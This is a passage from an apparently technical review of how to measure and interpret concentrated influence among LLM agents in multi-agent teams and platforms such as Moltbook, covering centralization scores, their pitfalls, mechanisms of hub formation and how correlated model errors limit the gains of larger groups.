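| Freeman degree centralization | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

### Why the wiring is not enough

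Every score based on the shares clearly separates the two star networks. Freeman degree centralization is at its maximum for both because it doesn't measure how much weight the hub gives the others.

The formula can distinguish the two stars if c is the influence share instead of the number of links, which doesn't reflect the difference between them. It then gives 0.23 for the equal-weight star and 0.64 for the self-weighting one. Freeman described degree only as an index of potential communication activity, and betweenness as an index of the potential to control communication.

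The score for a given wiring depends on which centrality measure is used. A five-agent chain scores 0.17 with degree and 0.42 with betweenness, and the tree from the software example scores 0.58 and 0.71. A star always scores 1 and a fully connected team always scores 0 with either measure, but the two scores often differ for networks in between.

Saberi and Aref (2025), in *Evaluating Global Measures of Network Centralization*, compared eleven centralization measures on six formal requirements and six types of test graph. The versions of Freeman's score based on degree, betweenness and closeness (how few steps separate an agent from the others) performed best, although each failed one formal requirement. A Gini coefficient calculated from the number of links did poorly. Even when rescaled to a maximum of 1, it gives a star graph only 0.5, so it is not interchangeable with a Freeman score.

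The comparison covered only graphs with two-way, unweighted links. For graphs with one-way links, Saberi and Aref recommend separate incoming and outgoing scores. A network of five agents in which one sends messages to the other four, and those four send none, scores 1 on outgoing links but 0.06 on incoming ones. If the links also carry weights, such as message counts, there is no single most centralized graph to compare with.

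### Choices that change the score

If five agents that never do anything join the equal-weight star, the Herfindahl index and the effective number stay the same, because zero shares add nothing to the sum of squares. The Gini, however, rises from 0.185 to 0.592. An analyst who counts every registered agent will therefore report a far more unequal group than one who counts only active agents, though no agent's influence has changed. Both counts are valid, since idle agents may be a sign that a team is larger than it needs to be, but the resulting Gini values are not comparable.

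Group size affects both scores even if every agent is active. The Gini coefficient cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred. Dividing by this maximum gives 0.23 for the equal-weight star and 0.64 for the self-weighting one. The Herfindahl index has a minimum of 1/n, and the usual correction is (H − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n). This lowers the equal-weight star's score from 0.243 to 0.05 and the self-weighting star's from 0.531 to 0.41. The self-weighting star then seems nearly eight times as concentrated as the other, up from about twice before the correction.

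*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) shows that two concentration scores can suggest opposite trends as a group grows. It measured how unevenly reasoning effort, rather than influence, was spread over groups of 8 to 512 agents. The Gini rose from 0.20 to 0.39, so effort was more unequal in the larger groups. The Gini's lower ceiling in small groups explains little of this rise, since correcting for it only raises the 8-agent figure to 0.23. The effective number rose from about 7 agents to about 328, so many more agents made a substantial contribution, although they were a smaller share of the group (64%, down from 88%).

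The k in a top-k share needs a definition, as the same table shows. Its "Top-1" column gives 0.04 for groups of eight agents. The largest of eight shares can't be smaller than 0.125, so the column can't show a single agent's share. It may show the share of the top 1% of agents.

The period covered can affect the score as much as who is in the group. In the self-weighting star, the effective number is 5 before anyone speaks, 2.76 after one round of discussion and 1.88 once opinions settle. The connections between members can also change over time. Saberi and Aref calculated centralization for a friendship network of high-school students in four surveys during one school year. Degree centralization was 0.22 in the first survey, then 0.75, 0.54 and 0.71.

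A related choice is whether to average the shares across tasks and then calculate the score, or calculate a score for each task and then average the scores. If each of five agents decides one fifth of the tasks alone, their average shares are 0.2 each, and the Herfindahl index of those averages is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents. The index for each task is 1. The average shares show which agents have the most influence over the long run, while the score for each task shows how much a single decision depends on one agent, which is often more useful for assessing reliability.

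#### Copies of one model

Many teams run several agents on the same language model. If the four outer agents of the equal-weight star are copies of one model and the hub runs on another, an analyst could treat the copies as a single unit with a combined share of 0.615. The effective number then falls from 4.12 to 1.90, and the outer agents' shared model replaces the hub as the most influential unit.

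The right count depends on the type of failure. The copies should count separately for a crash or a stolen password, which affects one agent at a time, but as one for a flaw in the model itself, which could affect all four. Instructions, tools and randomness can still make copies behave differently, so the right count for many errors will lie between the two. A simple solution is to report both.

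Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used a score meant to estimate the number of independent agents from the correlations between their actions. In their game, agents decided each round, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a limited resource. For N agents, the score is N² divided by the sum of the squared correlations over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. It runs from 1 for perfectly correlated agents to N for uncorrelated ones.

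Three agents with the same optimistic instructions scored 2.98 out of 3 on Mori and Johnson's measure of independence, higher than three coin-flippers at 2.80. But there was only one unit to share, and in 89% of rounds more than one of the optimistic agents asked for it. The score relies on correlation, which measures whether agents depart from their habits at the same time. As Mori and Johnson point out, agents with the same habits can therefore behave almost identically and still appear independent. The score also treats the correlation as zero if an agent never varies its choice, so three agents that made the same request in every round would get the maximum of 3. Counting how often copies make the same mistake on the same task would be a more direct test.

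### How uncertain a score can be

Few studies give a margin of error for a concentration score. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) gives one for a public platform where 22 agents earn credits by extending each other's chains of reasoning. The observations covered nine days in October 2026. The Gini of the agents' activity scores (their credits after taxes, refunds and bonuses) was 0.582 on 22 October, 0.579 on 24 October and 0.577 on 25 October.

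The 95% interval for the Gini ran from 0.41 to 0.72, so these figures are less stable than they look. Lei and Lei calculated the interval with the bootstrap. They drew 22 agents at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculated the Gini, and did this 10,000 times. With so few agents, the result depends heavily on whether the draw includes one of the leaders.

The interval needs careful interpretation. The 22 agents were the platform's entire population, so there was no wider group on the platform for them to represent. The interval shows how much the Gini might differ in another set of 22 agents drawn from a similar pool. It leaves out other sources of uncertainty, some of them large:

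- Merging agents that appeared to belong to one owner raised the Gini from 0.577 to 0.625.
- The platform listed six of the 22 agents as dead on 25 October. If those six had scores of zero (their individual scores are not in the paper), excluding them would have lowered the Gini to about 0.42.
- A Gini based on how many reasoning steps each agent had written was 0.745, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.84. One agent had written 8 steps and had a score of 7,782. Another had written 3,533 and had a score of 178.

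The date made the greatest difference. On 19 October the top four agents had 97.2% of the total score. With 22 agents, this implies a Gini of at least 0.79, which is above the upper end of the interval. By 22 October the top-4 share was about half, and it stayed there. The paper's first author, who runs the platform, changed its tax rules and rewards between these dates, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Measuring the top ten agents instead would have shown a much smaller drop. Their share must have been at least 97.2% on 19 October, because they include the top four, and it was still 92 to 93% afterwards.

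The score is closest to a measure of attention, since an agent earned credits partly because others built on its work. None of these figures measures influence, because nobody removed an agent or altered its contributions to find out what would change.

In a fixed team, the members are known, but their shares are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the concentration score is uncertain. An analyst should resample the tasks or runs, estimate the shares again each time, and see how much the score varies.

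Noise in the estimated shares also pushes the score upward. On average, the Herfindahl index of unbiased estimates exceeds the true index by the sum of the estimates' variances. If five agents are equally influential and each share has a standard error of 0.1, the index will average 0.2 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25. That is slightly more than the true index of the equal-weight star, so a small removal study could make a network without a hub look as if it had one.

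### Concentrated answers are not concentrated influence

Some papers on groups of agents report a Gini coefficient that does not measure shares of influence. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) studied whether bias grows as agents pass their reasoning along. In the simplest version, four identical agents form a chain. Each reads a question and the reasoning of everyone before it, then assigns probabilities to three people who differ in age, gender and race, such as candidates for priority in an organ transplant. The study used 70 questions and eight language models.

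The Gini coefficient in this study measures how unequal the three probabilities are. It rose along the chain, so later agents favoured one person more strongly than the first agent had. This describes the group's answers but doesn't show which agents were responsible for them. The first agent's preference may have dominated, or each agent may have added a little of its own.

A group's answers can be concentrated while its influence is evenly spread, and the reverse is also possible. If five equally influential agents are all certain of the same answer, the Gini of the answer probabilities is at its maximum and the Gini of influence is 0. If one of the five has all the influence and assigns every answer the same probability, the Gini of the answers is 0 and the Gini of influence is 0.8. The Gini in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measures how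 unevenly agents' choices fell on 48 songs, so it doesn't show how concentrated influence was among the agents.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* also shows why a report should include the formula. Its definition divides by one less than the number of options, so that the maximum is 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a Gini of 0.4 under that definition, but the paper's worked example gives 0.267, which results from dividing by the number of options. The main findings are ratios to the first agent's Gini, so they are the same under either formula, provided the paper uses one throughout. But a reader who compared the raw values with those of another paper could be misled, because with three options one formula gives values 50% higher than the other.

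### The minimum to report

A concentration score is interpretable only if the report also states:

- what the shares are shares of (influence, messages, rewards or something else) and, for influence, which outcome the analyst examined and what replaced each agent's contribution;
- how many agents there were, and whether the count includes inactive agents and treats copies of one model as separate;
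- the period, the number of rounds and the set of tasks, and whether averaging came before or after scoring;
- the formula, with any correction for group size;
- the shares themselves or, in a large group, at least the largest share and the effective number;
- an interval, and whether it comes from resampling agents, tasks or runs.

The self-weighting star has five agents, all active and counted separately. An agent's influence is the weight of its original opinion in the group's average final opinion, calculated from the DeGroot model after opinions have settled. The hub's share is 0.714 and each other agent's is 0.071, which gives an uncorrected Herfindahl index of 0.531 and an effective number of 1.88. These figures have no uncertainty interval because the weights are assumed rather than estimated.

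## How a few agents come to hold most of the influence

The hub of the self-weighting star has 71% of the influence because the example gives its opinion that much weight. In a working team, some of an agent's influence comes from the designers' choice of connections, instructions and language model. The rest develops while the agents work and can become uneven even among agents that start out identical.

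### Influence by design

Designers can change an agent's influence by choosing whose answer counts as the team's result. Suppose the discussion in each five-agent star stops after one round. If the result is the average of all five opinions, the self-weighting hub's share of influence is 0.56. If the hub alone delivers the result, its share rises to 0.80. The same change lowers the equal-weight hub's share from 0.44 to 0.20, because that hub has given all five original opinions the same weight. Putting one agent in charge of the final answer can therefore spread influence more evenly if that agent gives enough weight to the others' opinions.

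The roles that Bause and colleagues assigned in some agents' instructions also changed how much influence those agents had, and the pattern was similar across the language models they tried. The agents in a group all ran on the same model, so the difference came from the instructions. But giving an agent a job title may have little effect on its own. In the coding teams that Destefanis and Aste logged, no hub formed around the agent named as coordinator.

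In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Kavana Venkatesh and Jiaming Cui measured how much of a group's work the most active 10% of its agents did. These agents did 17% of the work in chains, 21% in hierarchies, and 32% in both stars and fully connected groups. Unevenness is expected in a star because everything passes through the hub, but no agent in a fully connected group has a better position than any other. The agents also had the same language model, basic instructions and tools, so the unevenness must have developed during the work.

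### Activity that attracts more activity

Venkatesh and Cui explain this concentration of influence by preferential attachment, in which whatever already has many connections gains new ones faster. They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents about 98,000 times on question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. Their main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

The logs break each run into claims, which are intermediate results such as a proposed fix for a bug. Another agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate part of the work it calls for. Everything that descends from one original claim forms a cascade. When an agent chooses which claim to work on next, the model gives claim i the probability

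P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β

Here xᵢ is the number of steps that have already built on claim i, and β sets how strongly past activity attracts more. If β is 0, all claims are equally likely to attract the next step. If β is 1, as in the model of growing networks that Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, a claim with 100 steps built on it is 100 times as likely to attract the next one as a claim with a single step. Venkatesh and Cui estimated β at 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, which makes the busier claim only about 2.1 times as likely.

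The rule also applies to claims, not agents. If nine agents respond to a tenth agent's claim, the rule explains why the claim is popular, but the nine responders do the work. The claim's author becomes one of the most active agents only if it keeps returning to defend or revise the claim. Venkatesh and Cui argue that this happens, and across their conditions β and the top 10%'s share had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation doesn't establish that agents return to their own claims, because deeper tasks could increase both.

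Effort did become more uneven as the groups grew:

| Agents | Share of effort, most active 10% | Gini coefficient | Effective number as a fraction of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 512 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The table leaves out the paper's "Top-1" column, which can't show the share of a single agent.

"Elites" is a strong word for these figures, since even in the largest groups the most active tenth of the agents did less than a third of the work. The figures also measure activity rather than influence, because they count the claims each agent wrote.

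Chance could account for much of the rise. Venkatesh and Cui compare the shares with perfect equality, but agents that write claims at random don't end up with equal counts, and the fewer claims each one writes, the more unequal the counts are. If 8 agents wrote about six claims each on average, chance alone would give a Gini of about 0.20 and an effective fraction of 0.87. If 512 agents wrote about two each, it would give 0.39 and 0.67. These values are very close to those reported. Agents in the larger groups may well have written less, because the number of agents per subtask rose from about two to about nine. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, since it doesn't obviously explain why stars are so much more uneven than chains. But to show that large groups concentrate effort, Venkatesh and Cui would need to compare their figures with those for groups that choose claims at random.

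#### Disagreement that nobody resolves

Venkatesh and Cui link uneven effort to failure through an "integration bottleneck," in which agents start new lines of work faster than they combine them. Merges make up 19% of the steps in a median-sized cascade but only 8% in the largest 1% of cascades, while contradictions rise from 21% to 34%.

Among the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, compared with about 52% of all GPT-4o-mini runs. The high-intensity runs that failed had more contradictions and fewer merges than those that succeeded. Unresolved disagreement may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may have produced both the disagreement and the failures.

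These results don't show that concentration is the cause. When Venkatesh and Cui repeated the experiment with other language models, the groups with the most concentrated effort were the most successful. The top 10% of agents did 25% of the work in groups running GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest success rate of the four models. In groups running Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, the top 10% did 14% of the work and the success rate was 27%. A more capable model probably both sustains longer exchanges and solves more tasks.

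The proposed remedy, Deficit-Triggered Integration, makes the agents merge their work when a cascade has spread too far. For each cascade, the system keeps track of a deficit:

Δ = a·t^b − M

In this formula, t is the number of steps since the last forced merge, and M is the number of merges in that stretch of the cascade. The constants a and b come from ordinary runs and describe how fast disagreement usually grows in that kind of group and task. The threshold also comes from ordinary runs: it is the average deficit at which cascades ended, plus one standard deviation. When Δ passes the threshold, the system

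1. collects the latest output from every open branch of the cascade;
2. has a language model combine them into one claim that records what the agents agree on and settles what they don't;
3. sends that claim to the group as the new starting point, and restarts the count.

This produced relative gains in success rate ranging from 2% (question answering in chains) to 12% (planning in densely connected groups). Planning tasks succeeded 45% of the time on average, so a 12% gain would be about five and a half percentage points.

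The remedy also reduced the share of effort that came from the most active agents, but the gains can't be attributed to that change. Each intervention also gives the group a summary of its work, which could help whether or not effort becomes more even. A comparison with the same number of merges at random moments would show whether the timing matters. Testing whether concentration matters would require evening out the agents' activity without adding summaries.

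### Confident and stubborn agents

In the influence shares that Bause and colleagues fitted for their groups of five agents, a few agents had most of the influence on each question. Activity doesn't explain why agents would give one agent's opinion more weight than another's, so the researchers looked for an explanation in what each agent believed before the discussion.

The best predictor was confidence. To measure it, Bause and colleagues used the probabilities that an agent gave to the d possible answers before it had read any messages:

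C = 1 + (1/log d) Σ s log s

The sum runs over the possible answers, and s is the probability the agent gives each one. C is 0 if the agent considers all answers equally likely and 1 if it is certain. With four possible answers, C is 0.88 for an agent that gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 0.32 for an agent that gives one answer 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

An agent's confidence relative to the rest of its group predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. Bause and colleagues divided each agent's confidence by that of the second most confident agent. If the two agents in the example are the most confident in their group, the first scores 0.88/0.32, or about 2.7. If another agent is as confident as the first, the first agent's score drops to 1, even though its own belief has not changed.

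On new data, a statistical model based on confidence and other characteristics, such as how closely an agent's initial view agreed with the group's, explained about 70% of the variation in influence. Another model predicted whether a given agent would be the most influential in its group and was right about 90% of the time. However, only one agent in five can be the most influential, so always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time.

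Stubbornness was also closely related to influence, but the Friedkin-Johnsen model partly guarantees this, because the formula for an agent's equilibrium share of influence multiplies by the agent's own stubbornness. An agent with no stubbornness therefore has no influence at equilibrium if it can hear, directly or through others, from any agent with some stubbornness. Because stubbornness in these groups was probably very low, influence after the five rounds may have been less concentrated than the equilibrium shares suggest.

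The model also tends to overestimate the influence of confident agents. It treats every opinion as a weighted average of the original ones, so in the model the group can never become more certain than its most certain member was at the start. Suppose four agents give answer A a probability of 0.7 and a fifth gives it 0.95. After a discussion in which they find each other's arguments convincing, all five settle on 0.9. A weighted average of 0.7 and 0.95 equals 0.9 only if the fifth agent has 80% of the weight. But all five preferred A from the beginning, and the group would most likely have chosen it without the fifth agent.

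Better evidence comes from what agents did when they disagreed with the majority. Confident agents were less likely than unconfident ones to switch to the majority's answer, which can be shown without a fitted model by comparing answers before and after. In one discussion among agents running GPT-5.4 Mini, the most confident agent was in the minority and the majority switched to its answer. The share of such disagreements in which the majority switches to the confident agent's answer would be a more convincing measure than the fitted shares.

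Agents running Qwen2.5-14B were less confident than those running the other two models, but they were also less likely to give in to the majority. Confidence may therefore predict an agent's influence among copies of the same model but not in a mixed group. Within a group, agents that knew the answer tended to have more influence, although stubbornness was more strongly related to influence. According to Bause and colleagues' theorem, a group gains from following its confident members only if their confidence is reliable enough.

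### Groups that mix language models

Many teams combine one strong model with several cheaper ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested which model's view such a group adopts when no view is better than another.

The experiments used a naming game, in which agents have to choose a name for the same object. A typical group had 24 agents: eight running a large model, eight a medium one and eight a small one from the same family, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Each agent remembered the last 20 names it had heard. Each model started with its own name for the object, a meaningless string such as "fmhja", which filled the memories of all eight of its copies. The program then repeatedly picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker said one of the three names, and the listener stored it and forgot the oldest name in its memory. The instructions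 didn't ask the agents to agree, but nearly all groups eventually settled on one name.

In all seven model families, the strongest model's name won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. With Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, the largest model won 78% of 108 games, compared with 33% expected by chance. When Minegishi and colleagues put 12 agents running a larger model against 12 running a smaller one, the larger model's win rate ranged from 67% of 48 games (GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini) to 83% (two sizes of Qwen 3.5).

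This is one of the cleaner demonstrations of influence among AI agents. The researchers rotated the names between the models, so the pattern couldn't come from one name being more attractive. When they gave the strong model a different name, the group usually ended up using that one.

Because there were eight copies of each model, the result doesn't show how influential any single copy was. But the researchers also played the game with only three agents, one for each size of Gemma 4. The largest model won 50% to 72% of these games, and it did better when the agents had longer memories. A single agent can therefore lead a group because of the model it runs on, even without a special role or position.

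#### Why the stronger model wins

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how consistently a model repeats whatever is most common in its memory. With two names in use, if a fraction m of an agent's memory consists of one name, the probability that the agent says it is

x = m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

The number w is the model's assertion strength. An agent with w = 0 says each name as often as it occurs in its memory. If one name fills 60% of the memory, an agent running the smallest Gemma model (w = 2.52) says that name 72% of the time, and an agent running the largest (w = 3.44) says it 77% of the time. This small difference recurs every time the agents speak.

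At the start, an agent's own name fills its memory. An agent running a large model keeps repeating that name as other names begin to reach it, while one running a small model becomes less consistent. The large model is following the majority in its memory, so if a rival name becomes the majority there, it will repeat the rival just as consistently. This is probably how the smallest model won 7% to 9% of games in the three families the researchers analysed in this way. The large model therefore differs from an agent with high stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which always returns to its original opinion.

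The researchers conjecture that large models have greater assertion strength because they are better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the text they are given. They estimated the strengths from the same games whose winners they wanted to explain, so the match between strength and victory shows that the account is consistent, but not that it can predict the winners of other games. For the commercial models, the same calculation didn't separate the large model from the medium one.

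It is also unclear whether size or general ability matters more. When Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B played each other, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, with no clear winner. If test scores determined influence, Gemma should have won easily, because the developers report that it scored 85% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, while Qwen 2.5 32B scored 69%.

Real teams exchange arguments, and many of their questions have right answers. A small model that finds a failing test can show the others the result, but nothing in the naming game could prove a name wrong. The game is closest to arbitrary choices, such as a file format or a naming convention. When one strong model joins several weak ones, the team will probably adopt the strong model's preference on these choices fairly often.

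### A disruptive agent that draws the replies

An agent can also become the centre of a discussion because the others object to it. *The Spiral of Attention* reports a 32-session experiment in which some groups included a disruptive agent. One type, the Cynic, was emotionally negative, and another, the Contrarian, raised logical objections.

If replies had been spread equally, each agent would have received 25% of them. The Cynic received 60.8% of the replies in its groups, and the Contrarian received 34.4% in its own. The Gini coefficient of the replies was 0.385 in groups with a Cynic, 0.118 in groups with a Contrarian and 0.026 in groups with neither. The Cynic's groups were about halfway to the maximum of 0.75, which a group of four reaches when every reply goes to one agent. The Cynic was not assigned a central position, but the other agents replied to it so often that the network came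 close to a star.

But the other agents responded to the Cynic's dissent without adopting it, so the Cynic may have drawn most of the attention but had little influence on the outcome. A graph of the replies would look the same if the Cynic had convinced all the others.

The Cynic could still have affected the outcome indirectly. It received 60.8% of replies, which left the other three agents with about 13% each, roughly half an equal share. If one of them had made a useful suggestion, fewer agents would have discussed it. Rerunning the sessions with neutral messages in place of the Cynic's would reveal such an effect, which comparing the agents' views with the Cynic's would miss.

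The paper suggests that training models to maximise engagement could accidentally create hierarchies among agents. Its experiment varied the agents' instructions rather than their training, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Hubs on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, thousands of agents interact without a common task. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected the platform's posts on 2 February 2026 and built a graph with an arrow from each commenter to the agent it answered. The graph had 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

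Well-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones, as in a star-shaped network. To check whether this happened only because some agents had many more links than others, Hou and Ji randomly rewired the graph while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links. The tendency was stronger in the real graph than in the rewired ones. Agents also seldom replied to those who had commented on their posts, so much of the attention flowed in one direction.

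*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed the platform for 30 days from late January 2026. The top 1% of its 11,874 agents accounted for 29% of engagements such as comments and upvotes. *MoltGraph* covers a longer period than the other dataset but contains fewer agents, so the two must have captured different parts of the platform and aren't directly comparable.

Ranking is one way hubs could form on such a platform. Comments and upvotes make a post more visible, which brings it more comments and upvotes. This works like preferential attachment, except that the site's software directs the attention. Groups of agents can exploit the ranking by acting together. Mukherjee and colleagues identified posts on which several agents had commented or voted at nearly the same time. These posts had about 506% more early interactions than similar posts without such a burst, and appeared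 about 243% more often in the researchers' snapshots of the site's feeds.

The first of these figures is partly circular, because a post counts as coordinated only if several agents interacted with it soon after it appeared. The second is more informative, since appearing in a feed isn't part of the definition, but it doesn't prove that the bursts caused the visibility. A post that many agents independently found interesting would also attract a burst of comments and a place in the feed. The researchers describe the figures as associations.

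All of this concerns how much attention agents get. Li, Li and Zhou studied the same platform, Moltbook, and found that agents' posts didn't become more similar to the posts they had commented on. The hubs may therefore have had a large audience but little effect on what that audience wrote.

The accounts may also not have acted entirely on their own. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI, because people write the agents' instructions and set their goals. An agent may have become a hub because its owner told it to comment on everything, and the concentration would then be a result of human design. *MoltGraph* also includes accounts that no human had claimed through the site's verification process. Mukherjee and colleagues kept these accounts because excluding them would have biased the sample, and they don't treat verification as proof of authenticity.

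Measured concentration also depends on whether accounts with the same owner are counted together. If one person runs ten of the most popular accounts, treating them as separate agents understates that person's influence. On the much smaller platform that Lei and Lei studied, merging accounts that appeared to have the same owner raised the Gini coefficient. The same correction could make Moltbook look more concentrated than either study reports.

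## When concentrated influence makes a group's answers better or worse

Agents that work normally still make mistakes. Some estimate too high and others too low. Whether concentrated influence helps a group of such agents depends on how much their mistakes cancel out and on whether the influential agents make fewer mistakes.

### Independent errors

Suppose five agents each estimate how many hours a software project will take. The group's result is the average of their original estimates, weighted by their influence shares. If agent i has share sᵢ and error eᵢ, the group's error is the sum of sᵢeᵢ over all agents.

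Assume that no agent tends to guess too high or too low, that every agent's error has the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors are independent. Multiplying an error by sᵢ multiplies its variance by sᵢ², and the variances of independent errors add up. The variance of the group's error is therefore

Σ sᵢ²σ² = σ²H

where H is the Herfindahl index. With equal shares, H is 0.2, so the group's error variance is a fifth of a single agent's. It is 0.243σ² in the equal-weight star and 0.531σ² in the self-weighting star. If one agent working alone is typically off by 10 hours, the group is typically off by 4.5 hours with equal shares, 4.9 in the equal-weight star and 7.3 in the self-weighting one.

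The effective number of agents is therefore roughly the number of independent agents whose plain average would be as accurate as the group's answer. The self-weighting star has five agents but an effective number of 1.88, so its answer is about as accurate as the plain average of two independent agents.

### A hub that is more accurate than the others

Concentration reduces accuracy here only because all five agents are equally accurate. If some are more accurate than others, the best average gives each agent a share inversely proportional to its error variance. In the self-weighting star, the hub's share (0.714) is ten times that of each outer agent (0.071). These shares are optimal only if the hub's error variance is a tenth of each outer agent's, so its typical error is about a third as large.

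A hub can be less accurate than that and still improve on equal shares. The next table gives the variance of the group's error as a multiple of an outer agent's variance, for hubs of different accuracy.

| Hub's error variance, relative to the others' | Equal shares | Equal-weight star | Self-weighting star | Hub alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.169 | 0.276 | 0.5 |
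| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.139 | 0.173 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.1 |

The self-weighting star, whose hub has a 71% share of influence, is as accurate as a group with equal shares when the hub's variance is about 0.3 times that of the other agents. For the equal-weight star, whose hub has a 38.5% share, the figure is about 0.6. A modest advantage in accuracy therefore justifies a modest concentration of influence, but a 71% share is justified only if the hub is much more accurate than the others.

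### Errors that agents share

Agents that run on similar language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together by the same amount. The variance of the group's error now includes a term for every pair of agents:

σ² [Σ sᵢ² + r Σ sᵢsⱼ]

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different agents. Because the shares add up to 1, the two sums also add up to 1, so the second one equals 1 − H. The variance is then

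σ² [r + (1 − r)H]

Concentrating influence changes only the part of the group's error that agents don't share, 1 − r, and leaves the shared part, r, the same.

| Correlation between errors | Equal shares | Equal-weight star | Self-weighting star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.531 |
| 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.546 | 0.718 |
| 0.8 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

When agents' errors are independent, the self-weighting star's variance is 2.7 times that of equal shares. It is 38% higher than that of equal shares when the errors have a correlation of 0.4, and only 8% higher at 0.8. Concentration matters less when agents share their mistakes, because dividing influence evenly then cancels out less of the error.

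For n agents with equal shares, the formula simplifies to σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this case for yes-or-no votes and converts it to an effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. This number can't exceed 1/r however many agents join, so at a correlation of 0.4, a thousand agents have an effective sample size of less than 2.5.

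Correlation also strengthens the case for giving an accurate hub more weight. If the ratio of the hub's typical error to the others' is no larger than the correlation r, the best average gives the other agents no weight. At a correlation of 0.4, a hub with a tenth of the others' variance has a typical error of 0.32 of theirs, so its optimal share is 1 instead of 0.714. The others mostly repeat the hub's errors and add larger ones of their own.

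#### How correlated language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make a group less diverse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

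These rates show that models share misconceptions, but they are not the r in the formula, which Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. It was 0.35 and 0.33 on two similar sets of questions, and 0.44 when the models picked the better of two responses to a prompt.

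Nine votes with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Mixing developers helped little, since the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation to 0.46.

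Larger panels reach the same ceiling. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three collections of questions and found that 32 models provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports 1.6 effective votes for five models. That calculation seems to use the models' answers rather than their errors. If so, it also counts agreement on correct answers as dependence, which makes the models look less independent than they are.

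With errors this correlated, giving all the influence to the best model can beat an equal vote. On Kohli's second set of questions, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and a majority vote of the nine models 77.7%. On the Colombian legal questions, the best model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But these comparisons choose the best model by its score on the same questions, which a working team wouldn't have in advance. The advantage also disappeared on Kohli's first set, where the best model scored 71.8% and the majority 72.0%.

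Choosing members that make different mistakes is an alternative to concentrating influence. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, but largely duplicated the others. The researchers used the correct answers to search for good swaps, so a team without them would probably gain less.

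All of these models answered separately, so the correlations describe agents' opinions at the start of a discussion, before they read each other's arguments. Reading those arguments can correct errors or spread them.

### Large groups and the truth

The variance formula implies that as a group with independent errors grows, its error vanishes only if H approaches zero. H lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so it approaches zero exactly when the largest share does.

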